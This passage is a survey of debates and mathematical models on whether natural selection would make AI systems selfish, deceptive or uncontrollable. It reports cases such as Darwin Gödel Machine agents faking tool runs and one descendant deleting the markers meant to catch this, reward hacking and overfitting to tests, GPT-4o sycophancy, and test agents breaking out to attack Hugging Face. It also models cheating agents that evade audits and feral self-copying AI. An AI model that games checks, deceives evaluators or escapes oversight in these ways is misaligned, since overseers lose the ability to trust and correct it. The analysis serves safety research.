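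The companies' figures mainly show who produces new variants. People still set the aims and can decide which results to keep, much as in Harris's model. If AI produced a larger share of the variants, the transmission term would grow, but the selection term would still include human choices.

### When the target is wrong

In the basic model, the evaluator's target is the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao also work out what happens when the target is wrong. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.8, but the evaluator favours variants close to 0.7 and the agent also learns towards 0.7. Regret measured against the evaluator's target shrinks as fast as it did with the right target, and extra variants make it shrink faster. True regret, measured against 0.8, falls from 0.193 to 0.026 nats and then stays there, however long the search continues. If the target were 0.3, true regret would rise to 0.534 nats, even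 though the evaluator's scores would still improve steadily.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents sometimes claimed to have run software tools that they had not run. The researchers used markers in the logs to detect this, and one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Less dramatic failures, such as overfitting, are common. The programming contests in Pelleriti and colleagues' sample have public tests, which the systems could use, and hidden tests, which decide the result. Rescoring the programs on the hidden tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

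Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve, discovering constraints they had not thought to write down and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions. These experts could recognise an invalid solution, but people may not be able to recognise a failure when the goal is honesty or a safe successor to the present system.

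In Lo and Zhao's model, selection eventually corrects the error, because the environment still rewards the true best behaviour and the lineage that already has it outgrows the lineage with the wrong target. The correction takes longer when the error is smaller, so an agent that gets most of the way to the right behaviour can keep its remaining mistake for a very long time. With a target of 0.7, a fit lineage that starts at one in a million needs more than 500 generations to reach half the population, compared with 72 if the other lineage had learned nothing. With a target of 0.3, it needs fewer than 30.

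### Slow selection as a check on fast learning

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a broader version of this argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He proposes that many systems have a fast inner process that learns from convenient signals and a slow outer process that selects by results. A firm's managers follow forecasts and sales targets, which give quick feedback but can mislead them. The slow process is bankruptcy, which gives perhaps one bit of information after many years and doesn't reveal which of a million decisions was at fault. But a firm whose internal measures no longer reflect what its customers want will eventually run out of money, even if those measures look good.

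In one of Gwern's examples, DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Within each game, an agent learned from internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. Because an agent could collect many of these rewards and still lose, the training program replaced weak agents after each set of matches with altered copies of agents that won more often. The alterations included changes to the internal rewards. Agents improved mostly through learning, while selection kept that learning directed at winning.

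Gwern treats pain as a similar check on human planning. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know that fire damages skin. Most people cannot choose to stop feeling pain, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could edit the markers that were meant to catch them.

Selection works as a backstop only if some lineage has avoided the error. In Lo and Zhao's model, one lineage has the right behaviour from the start. If every AI company trained its models against the same flawed tests, customers would have no better product to switch to, so selection would have nothing to favour. Failures must also be small enough for others to survive. Rivals can take over when one firm fails, but no one could do so after a disaster that affected everyone.

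The outer process may also reward behaviour that people don't want, because in the model the "true" best behaviour is by definition the one that leaves the most descendants. A company that sells an addictive chatbot, for example, can stay in business for decades. Selection would correct an agent that was bad at surviving, but it might just as readily remove a scruple that people wanted the agent to keep, if that scruple made the agent less likely to survive.

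People can build faster checks that don't require anyone to go bankrupt. Programming contests use hidden tests this way, and Lo and Zhao recommend independent evaluation of AI systems for the same reason. Gwern quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that scientists let their false theories die in their place. Such checks depend on evaluators that the agent cannot see or alter, and on people willing to reject an improvement that looks good by every other measure.

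Gwern also explains why the market's check on firms is fairly weak. Firms vary, and some fail, but they copy themselves badly. A successful company's new division may have none of the qualities that made the company successful. Bankruptcy therefore removes the worst firms without steadily improving the rest. By contrast, exact copies of an AI system that ran one business well could run a thousand others. Selection among those businesses could then accumulate improvements, which selection among human firms has rarely done.

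## Whether selection would return among AI systems

Exact copying would let selection among AI systems accumulate improvements, but it doesn't determine which systems people would copy or how those systems would behave. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to favour systems that deceive people and resist shutdown. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people are breeding AI systems much as they bred dogs. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry agree that people control the breeding for now, but fear that this won't last. All of them accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they disagree about who or what will do the selecting.

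### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects many varied AI agents rather than a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt general models to their own purposes. New systems will also resemble older ones. Developers can copy a model's files, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse architectures, data sets and training environments that worked before. Some systems will spread more than others, since people copy and imitate whatever is accurate, cheap or popular.

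So far the argument implies only that some kinds of AI system will become more common. Hendrycks argues that competition between firms and between states will decide which ones. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have every option the first company's agents have, plus some illegal ones that may be profitable. A company that checks every decision will also lose business to one that lets its agents act alone. Managers may dislike both trends and follow them anyway to stay in business. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection. In his view, someone who picks the most competitive system is mostly responding to pressures they did not choose.

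His evidence comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Developers moved from such programs to deep learning because it performed better, even though they lost that transparency.

Finally, Hendrycks argues that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. He imagines one AI system that its operator can easily switch off and another so built into daily work that switching it off would disrupt that work. The operator is more likely to remove the first, even if neither system has any wish to survive. Software generations could last minutes, so such differences might add up quickly.

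Animals also help one another, and Hendrycks considers whether the causes of altruism would protect people. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer in return, which may not last. Help between relatives follows a rule by the biologist William Hamilton, in which a gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

Here b is the number of offspring the recipient gains, c is the number the helper loses, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 0.5, so selection favors giving up one offspring if the sibling gains more than two. Humans and AI systems have no common descent, so r between them is 0, while two exact copies of a model have an r of 1. Under this rule, copies therefore have a reason to help one another but no reason to help people. Competition between groups would protect people only if groups that included humans did better than groups of AI systems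 alone. Moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them.

### From "selected" to "selfish"

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without any intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, uses the word for traits that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI system behaves selfishly if it takes over an office worker's job or helps to develop a more capable successor that people understand less well. Selection will favour many such traits, since spreading is part of the definition. But spreadsheets also put bookkeepers out of work as they spread, so selfishness in this sense does not imply that a system would resist deletion.

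The lion example supports a prediction about a narrower kind of behaviour, acting to survive and gain resources against the wishes of the people in charge. Selection favours such behaviour only if it leads to more copies. Suppose that agents that secretly break rules earn more money, so their owners make 5 per cent more copies of them each month than of honest agents. Suppose too that the owners delete any cheats exposed by audits. If audits expose 2 per cent of the cheats each month, the cheats leave 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029 copies for every copy of an honest agent, and they slowly take over. If audits expose 10 per cent, the figure is 0.945 and the cheats decline. The threshold is a detection rate of about 4.8 per cent. Hendrycks's conclusion requires detection to stay below such a threshold, and his general premises cannot establish that it will.

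Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that it applies to AI, but a dog breeder's kennel also meets those conditions. His case that it produces selfishness relies on wild species, where nobody chose which individuals reproduced. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because breeders like them. Saying that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders into copying them is not strictly wrong, but it adds nothing to that explanation.

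### Domestication as the better model

Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. It places populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately they copy and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Boudry and Friederich use this framework, with some dimensions of their own, to compare AI systems with the clearest biological cases:

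| Dimension | Clear case of Darwinian evolution | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, because developers borrow from one another |
| Selection | By an environment without aims | By developers, customers and regulators |

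They consider the last row the most important. Even if all the variation were random, an intelligent selector could still decide what to select for.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Many dog breeds are gentle and obedient because people kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack them. Boudry and Friederich regard present AI systems as domesticated in the same sense. A company decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not arise from altered copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. If developers remove systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, those traits will lower a system's fitness.

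Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selects the most lethal weapons has complete control over their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing for many generations without human control would probably evolve drives for survival and dominance, but they deny that market competition, however ruthless, is competition of this kind.

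Hendrycks replies that if systems know how people select them, an agent that already wants to survive might hide this during tests, much as a dog would hide its aggression if it understood what happens to dogs that bite. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it was meant to explain. For selection to be the cause, deceit would have to increase a little in each generation without the developers noticing and selecting against it. Their answer limits what selection can explain, but it doesn't show that deceitful systems are unlikely. A system might acquire the wrong goal in training, or protect itself because almost any goal is easier to achieve if it keeps running. Boudry and Friederich leave aside this second possibility, known as instrumental convergence.

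They also suggest that blind selection is losing its place in the world generally. By their figures, humans and domesticated livestock make up more than 96 per cent of mammal mass, and people partly control how those animals evolve. A superintelligent AI would have even less reason to leave its development to a slow, unguided process. This is one of the more direct arguments that advanced AI would end natural selection, but it applies only to what a designer controls. A farmer decides which cows to breed but not whether a neighbour's farm grows faster. Similarly, an AI system could plan every detail of its successors and still lose ground to a rival whose successors spread faster.

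### Whether buyers select for what they want

Domestication can keep AI systems safe only if the people who choose among them can also recognise the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power as industries that became safer under competition. Airlines that neglect safety can lose their customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

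Air travel has unusually good conditions for this kind of selection. Passengers share the danger, everyone hears about a crash, and investigators can usually find the cause. With AI, the buyer of a persuasive sales agent may profit while other people bear the harm, and a subtle error in a medical summary may go unnoticed for years. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI's wide uses and opaque workings make it harder to regulate. They compare this opacity to what breeders faced before genetics, when they also worked by trial and error and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. They think neither difficulty would favour selfishness in particular.

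A system can also spread by seeming useful, as Hendrycks points out, because users reward answers they believe are right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

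Hendrycks had predicted that people would object to removing charming systems, and the ratings did favour flattery, which served users badly. But OpenAI could still reverse the update and eventually retire the model. It acted quickly because the flattery was obvious, and a less obvious fault in the same training signal could have lasted much longer.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry compares companies that breed AI for engagement with tobacco companies, which design cigarettes to be addictive. He argues that the harm comes from people's pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but in making the comparison he concedes an important part of Hendrycks's case. Competition among human breeders can make a harmful trait common even if most people would rather it didn't exist, though it doesn't follow that a drive to seize power would be among those traits.

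### Breeder and ecosystem settings

In an April 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller and colleagues use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems must meet the usual conditions for selection and be complex enough for evolution to make them more complex still. By Boudry's account, the paper treats evolvable AI as possibly a more critical milestone than human-level intelligence. An evolving system can be dangerous without being intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no mind but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

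An ecosystem has no equivalent of a human breeder who chooses what gets copied. Tierra, a program that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is a small, contained example. Short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory and competed for space and processing time, and nobody specified what they should become. Some evolved into parasites that used other programs' instructions to copy themselves.

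Müller and colleagues doubt that animal breeding is a reassuring precedent for AI. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape. Boudry replies that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. His example is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves, while a general agent may be able to find security flaws or persuade its supervisor. But it shows that ability alone doesn't give a system a motive to escape.

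Evolution could make AI systems act as if they had a motive to evade control. Unless control is perfect, the systems that evade it go on reproducing, just as bacteria that resist antibiotics do. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, cites the fact that people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, as a sign of how hard evolving organisms are to remove. The comparison applies most clearly to AI systems that already copy themselves without permission. It applies to systems still under human control only if tests repeatedly miss the evasive variants and developers build on those variants.

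Openly published models are harder to classify, because anyone can download, alter and share them. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry points out that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and that breeders with many different aims are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. This is reassuring about traits that serve a single aim, but an ability to get past content filters could be useful to spammers, political campaigners and thieves, and their selection could still make it common.

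The paper recommends restricting the ability of AI systems to replicate, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favour deception. The HUN-REN centre's announcement says that, above all, humans must have central and complete control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such control would be difficult to impose on models that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

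### Is copying faithful and frequent enough?

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions without evolving anything complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that complexity depends on how accurately traits are passed on and for how many generations, as well as on competition and inheritance. Firms copy themselves badly, as Gwern also noted. If all resemblance between a company and its spin-offs disappears after four generations, selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations.

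Suppose selection improves a population's average by one point each generation, and poor copying then loses a fifth of everything gained so far. The average levels off at four points. If copying loses only a thousandth, the limit is 999 points. Human DNA changes at about one letter in 100 million per generation, so a useful gene can last long enough for it to spread and for other genes to build on it.

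Yudkowsky imagines nanodevices, microscopic machines that copy themselves. Their designers could protect the instructions so well that practically no altered copy would work. The machines could then multiply and even compete for materials without evolving, because they would never vary.

Computers can check each copy of an AI model's files and discard any that differ from the original, so copying errors provide almost no variation. Variation comes instead from developers, who might release a major model once or twice a year. In an essay, Yudkowsky calculated that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage needs an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. If each release counts as a generation, that would take 384 years at two releases a year. Large advantages spread much faster, but the calculation suggests that nearly all the improvement in major models comes from design.

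Selection could act much faster on the smaller parts around a model, such as instructions, stored memories, software tools and adapters (small sets of added parameters). An agent can change these within minutes and pass them on exactly. If a generation lasted one hour, 768 generations would take 32 days. Cumulative selection is therefore most plausible for these parts, although a person or process would have to make enough useful variants and remove the poor ones.

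AI systems can also borrow parts from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and colleagues compare this with gene transfer between bacteria, which can acquire antibiotic resistance from a different lineage instead of waiting for the right mutation. A language model might predict what it needs to copy itself and survive, then find code that does it. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because they think borrowing mixes lines of descent so much that selection no longer has much effect. The comparison with bacteria suggests a way to reconcile these views. A resistance gene that moves between species has its own line of descent, even if the bacteria's family tree is hard to draw. A piece of code could likewise spread through many AI systems because it gets copied more often, and selection would then act on the code instead of on whole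 systems.

### How close is uncontrolled copying?

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism in the summer of 2026. He agreed that blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous but thought his opponents had exaggerated how near it was. In their PNAS paper, they had given the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of a system edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry pointed out that its agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that humans chose.

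Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that controlled breeding can also go wrong. Developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails dangerously once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of finding the problem. At 100 million tasks a day, that system will fail dangerously about 100 times daily. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years. But every copy of a misjudged model has the same fault, whereas a breeder who misjudges a dog has only one dangerous animal.

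On timing, the reply cites preprints in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Starting a copy on a machine that researchers have prepared is much easier than finding, paying for and keeping servers in the outside world. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that success on its tests of the skills needed for self-copying had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent, but that models were still unlikely to manage the whole process in real conditions. The report predates the strongest current models.

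A reader of Boudry's essay objected that AI agents had already escaped, in the attack on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack showed that agents can break out of a setting their developers believed was isolated. But it would have started an ecosystem only if the agents had left copies that outlasted the attack, varied, and inherited whatever had helped them.

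Even then, an AI population would depend on computers that people build and power. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 essay, argues that machines can succeed humans only if they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. Complete independence would require chip factories and power stations, but software could do a great deal of damage long before that, just as a virus can spread without being able to build a cell.

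Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice. Domesticated species have done so many times, as *Getting Back to Nature* describes, although domestication often leaves them less able to thrive in the wild. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. However, a parasite dies out with its host species only if it depends on that species alone. A fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian has probably driven about 90 species extinct, since it can survive in others. Whether feral AI systems would need people therefore matters more than how parasites usually behave.

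The two sides also disagree about what counts as deception. Boudry accepts that language models produce deceptive text, but he denies that they deceive in the biological sense, because a model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. The GPT-4o episode suggests his claim is too strong. If developers train on users' ratings, a version that misleads people in ways they like may influence what the next version learns. That is a feedback loop, although a short one that depends on human decisions.

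The reply also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution has downsides too, and blames opposition to genetically modified rice for many cases of blindness that the rice's vitamin A could have prevented. He still supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, which is close to the main policy Müller and colleagues want.

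### Measuring the risk

A ban on uncontrolled evolution requires some way of recognising it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators examine five properties of an AI system together with its surrounding software:

- It can start new instances of itself.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances.
- It can vary these by rewriting, retraining or combining them.
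- Something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, user engagement or success in evading controls.
- It has access to browsers, cloud services, robots or other parts of the outside world.

Developers of high-impact agents would record each variant's origin, sign each variant so that it could be revoked, and test in advance whether shutdown works. An agent that could rent its own cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision would fail the assessment. These limits are sensible, but most of them are prohibitions and don't measure how strongly a system has each of the five properties. A system may have all five weakly and pose little danger, or suddenly gain one through a software update.

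The reproduction number used in epidemiology, which is the average number of people each infected person infects, could help show whether a feral AI system would spread. A disease spreads if the number is above one and dies out if it stays below one. Suppose that a feral AI system makes one new copy every ten days and that defenders delete each copy after an average of five days. Each copy then leaves half a copy on average, and the population soon disappears. If a variant hides well enough to last 20 days on average, each copy leaves two and the population doubles every generation. Investigators would have to know which copy came from which to estimate this number. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would help only if they also covered unauthorised copies.

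## A mathematical model of AIs that design their successors

Whether selection would make AI systems selfish depends on what people reward, how often they catch cheating and how much the systems change between generations. A mathematical model can show how these factors combine. In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had not offered one. Cowen wrote that biology and economics have many such models, and that he could not see why someone who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent had relied on verbal arguments.

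Cowen suggested that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI should evolve to please people, at least for a while. Cowen also suggested that people can pay AI systems by results, as employers pay salesmen they can't watch all day. In economic theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk may then work as hard as the employer could want, while a more cautious one does somewhat less. If AI systems did no useful work at all, people would stop investing in them.

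In Harris's model of April 2026, AI programs design their successors, and humans allocate computing power to those successors. The model does not include contracts, but it shows when these human choices would improve AI systems and when they would not.

### Why average fitness can fall

In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which is the usual reason for expecting evolution to improve a population. To get its simplest form, take fitness itself as the trait in the Price equation. With fitness counted in copies, the selection term is

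variance in fitness / average fitness

If every copy is as fit as its source, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. Suppose half of a population leaves one copy each and the other half leaves three. Average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5, to 2.5.

Now suppose that the fitter programs design new successors instead of copying themselves, and that these successors leave only 1.5 copies each. Selection still adds 0.5, but the transmission term is −1.125, so average fitness falls to 1.375. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) explains why this is consistent with Fisher's theorem, which covers only the part of the change due to selection. The transmission term is usually small in biology, but when an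 AI writes a very different successor, it can be much larger than the selection term, whether positive or negative.

Random mutation can also keep a population away from the highest fitness available. If high fitness requires a very precise combination of traits, most mutated offspring lose it. A less fit type that tolerates mutation can then win, which biologists call survival of the flattest. Harris gives the long-run growth factor for a population on a bell-shaped fitness peak:

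growth = peak fitness × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here d is the number of traits, and ν is the square of the ratio of typical mutation size to peak width. With two traits, a peak of fitness 2 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth factor of 0.76, so the population shrinks. A peak of fitness 1.5 that is ten times as wide gives 1.36.

Wilke and colleagues tested the idea with self-copying programs similar to those in Tierra. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how they made pairs of programs with a common ancestor compete, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The second was less fit but more robust, and it won when the mutation rate was high enough.

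### A tree of programs

Self-designing AI would be even further from Fisher's case. A mutation is small and a later one can reverse it, but an AI might write a successor that has almost nothing in common with itself. The number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of them would crash or do nothing, but enough would work that a lineage is very unlikely to repeat a program.

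Harris therefore places programs on a tree that branches forever. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors. Its code and the computer it runs on determine these probabilities, so humans control only the programs' fitness.

Without further assumptions, average fitness can fall indefinitely. If each program can design only one successor, and that successor is always half as fit, average fitness approaches zero and no rival lineage exists to take over. A decline can also be temporary, when a lineage passes through less fit designs on the way to fitter ones (crossing a "fitness valley").

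### Which lineages last

To predict which programs will have descendants in the distant future, Harris defines a quantity called the lineage exponent. If a program's lineage has size Z(s) after s generations, its lineage exponent is the value that

Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as s grows. It is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation. Some lineages fluctuate so much that no single value exists, and Harris then works with an upper and a lower limit.

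Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. From the fourteenth generation on, B's lineage is larger, and A's share shrinks towards zero, because B's exponent (1.2) is higher than A's (1.1). A larger early lead for A would only delay this.

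A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage contains the descendant's, but it can easily be lower. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The next step adds or subtracts 0.25, and the change halves at each step after that.

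Because the steps keep halving, later improvements cannot make up for an early mistake. Descendants of the 0.5 program can approach a fitness of 1 but never reach it, while descendants of the 1.5 program can approach 2. In this tree, each program's exponent equals the highest fitness its descendants can approach. The 1.5 program starts with half the population, and its lineage's share rises to 75, 90 and 96 per cent over the next three generations.

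The same process then repeats within the winning lineage. The program with a fitness of 1.75 can still lead to 2, but the one with 1.25 can lead only to 1.5, so its descendants' share shrinks too. Harris calls this winnowing. At each stage, programs that can't lead to the highest fitness may still leave many descendants for a while, but their share eventually vanishes.

Developers of self-improving agents face a similar problem, because an agent's present performance may not match its long-run prospects. *Hyperagents* (2026) observes that recursive improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on whether agents that are good at coding are also good at modifying themselves. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the combined performance of its descendants. These ratings can use only descendants that already exist, whereas a lineage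 exponent depends on all future ones.

### Locked copies

Harris proves that fitness will approach its maximum if fitness is bounded and a condition he calls η-locking holds. Fitness is bounded if no program the process can reach has a fitness above some finite limit. Under η-locking, every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies.

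Suppose that η is 0.1 and the best reachable fitness is 2. Some program will have a fitness above 1.9, say 1.95, and its locked copies will multiply by 1.95 every generation. All programs other than locked copies above 1.9 multiply more slowly. Those at or below 1.9 multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs above 1.9 may have a fitness of almost 2, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies above 1.9, so without those copies they multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

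Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 therefore come to make up almost the whole population. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 that began as one program in a million would need at most about 530 generations to become as numerous as all the programs below the 1.9 threshold combined. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so almost every program eventually has a fitness close to 2.

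A weaker condition, which Harris calls η-preservation, requires only that each program has a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness may still fluctuate forever. Locking prevents such fluctuation because a good program's copies cannot design bad successors.

If programs can be locked and fitness is bounded, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. Design would have produced every good program, but selection among faithful copies would determine which ones persisted. This fits the claim that selection stops being the source of new adaptations but contradicts the stronger claim that selection stops mattering.

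A computer can copy files exactly, so locking a program easily protects it from bad redesign. However, the locked copies must also keep their fitness forever, even as the world changes. A spam filter preserved from 2015 would do badly against today's spam, and its owner would have little reason to keep running it.

The guarantee no longer holds if fitness has no upper limit. Suppose each new program on one line is so much fitter than the last that its successors outnumber everything older. Of these successors, 10 per cent are locked copies, 1 per cent continue the line, and 89 per cent are failures with zero fitness. Average fitness then rises without limit, even though nearly nine in ten programs are failures at any time.

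### Fitness and human interests

High fitness is good for people only if programs with high fitness are also useful. Harris lets programs of the same fitness differ in usefulness and considers the average at each fitness level. If this average is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches the average at maximum fitness, which may not be the highest available. For example, if programs with a fitness of 1.5 have an average usefulness of 10, and those with the maximum fitness of 2 have an average of 4 because they are more addictive, the population's expected usefulness approaches 4.

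The result also requires a limit on how much harm a program can do. Suppose that one program in a billion does a trillion units of harm and every other program does one unit of good. The average is about 1 − 1,000 = −999, even though almost every program is beneficial. If harm has no limit, the expected outcome can be infinitely bad even as bad programs become ever rarer.

Deception can spread under less extreme assumptions. In Harris's model, a program's fitness is the sum of its gains from real capability and its gains from misleading human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. If capability can add at most 6 units and deception at most 2, only a program at both limits has the maximum fitness of 8. With locking, the population approaches that maximum. Honest programs with the same capability have a fitness of 6, so their share of the population shrinks.

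This assumes that deception is advantageous, which depends on how often people catch it, as in the earlier example of cheats and audits. But the population converges on the most advantageous strategy it can reach, so catching most kinds of deception is not enough if people miss even one advantageous kind.

### Can objective tests solve the problem?

Harris suggests giving out computing power according to automated scores on well-defined tasks, without human judgement, so programs would gain nothing by misleading an evaluator. A test with a maximum score could also keep fitness bounded.

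He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. His own theorem suggests this could be serious, because selection will maximise both real capability and points gained from flaws if a program's score is the sum of the two and they evolve independently. The objective test removes one reason to deceive people, but it can still be an imperfect measure. It should work best where a computer can check the whole result, as with a mathematical proof.

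*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines a related difficulty. In its model, humans penalise programs they judge to be self-serving by cutting the number of copies those programs leave. In one example, helping humans reduces a program's copies by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge a tenth of the programs that neither pretend nor escape. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, relative to a self-serving program that avoids all penalties.

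| Type of program | Penalty of 10% | Penalty of 30% | Penalty of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves itself | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Helps humans | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Pretends to help | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escapes control | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Genuine help is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Programs do better by serving themselves if the penalty is weaker, and if it is stronger, helpful programs lose more through mistaken penalties than they gain by not pretending. Halving the error rate would remove the upper limit in this example. But if pretending were less of a burden than helping, no penalty would make genuine help the best strategy.

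### What Harris leaves out

In Harris's model, AI programs do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what other programs and humans do. They also cannot merge their code or borrow parts from one another, although Müller and colleagues expect borrowing to be important. Cooperation could help evaluators if some programs reported others, or defeat them if programs covered for one another.

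The mathematics also treats the population as continuous, so a design with a one-in-a-billion chance still gets a tiny share and can grow from it. With a limited number of computers, that design might never be run. The theorems also describe what happens eventually, which could take too long to matter.

The most important omission is what happens if humans don't control the computing power. Harris's advice assumes that humans allocate it, but the theorems hold no matter who sets fitness. If AI systems could earn, steal or build their own computing power, the population would still move towards maximum fitness under the same conditions, but humans would no longer decide what counted as fit.

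### When AI systems need human help

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour helpful AI without direct human control over copying. In their main model, each AI instance either uses a fraction c of its resources to help humans, which they call aligned behaviour, or uses everything to copy itself. General benefits to humanity do not make alignment spread, because a richer human population supports all AI lineages, including those that did nothing to help.

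Alignment can spread as a kind of insurance. The instances of a lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so one failure can disable all of them. Suppose that such a failure occurs with probability p in each AI generation, and that people then restore only the instances that helped them. A lineage with no aligned instances is wiped out by the first failure, like the plant with only wet-type seeds. If AI lineages cannot recover alone, the share of aligned behaviour that gives the fastest long-run growth is

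p / c

up to a maximum of 1. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, it is 20 per cent.

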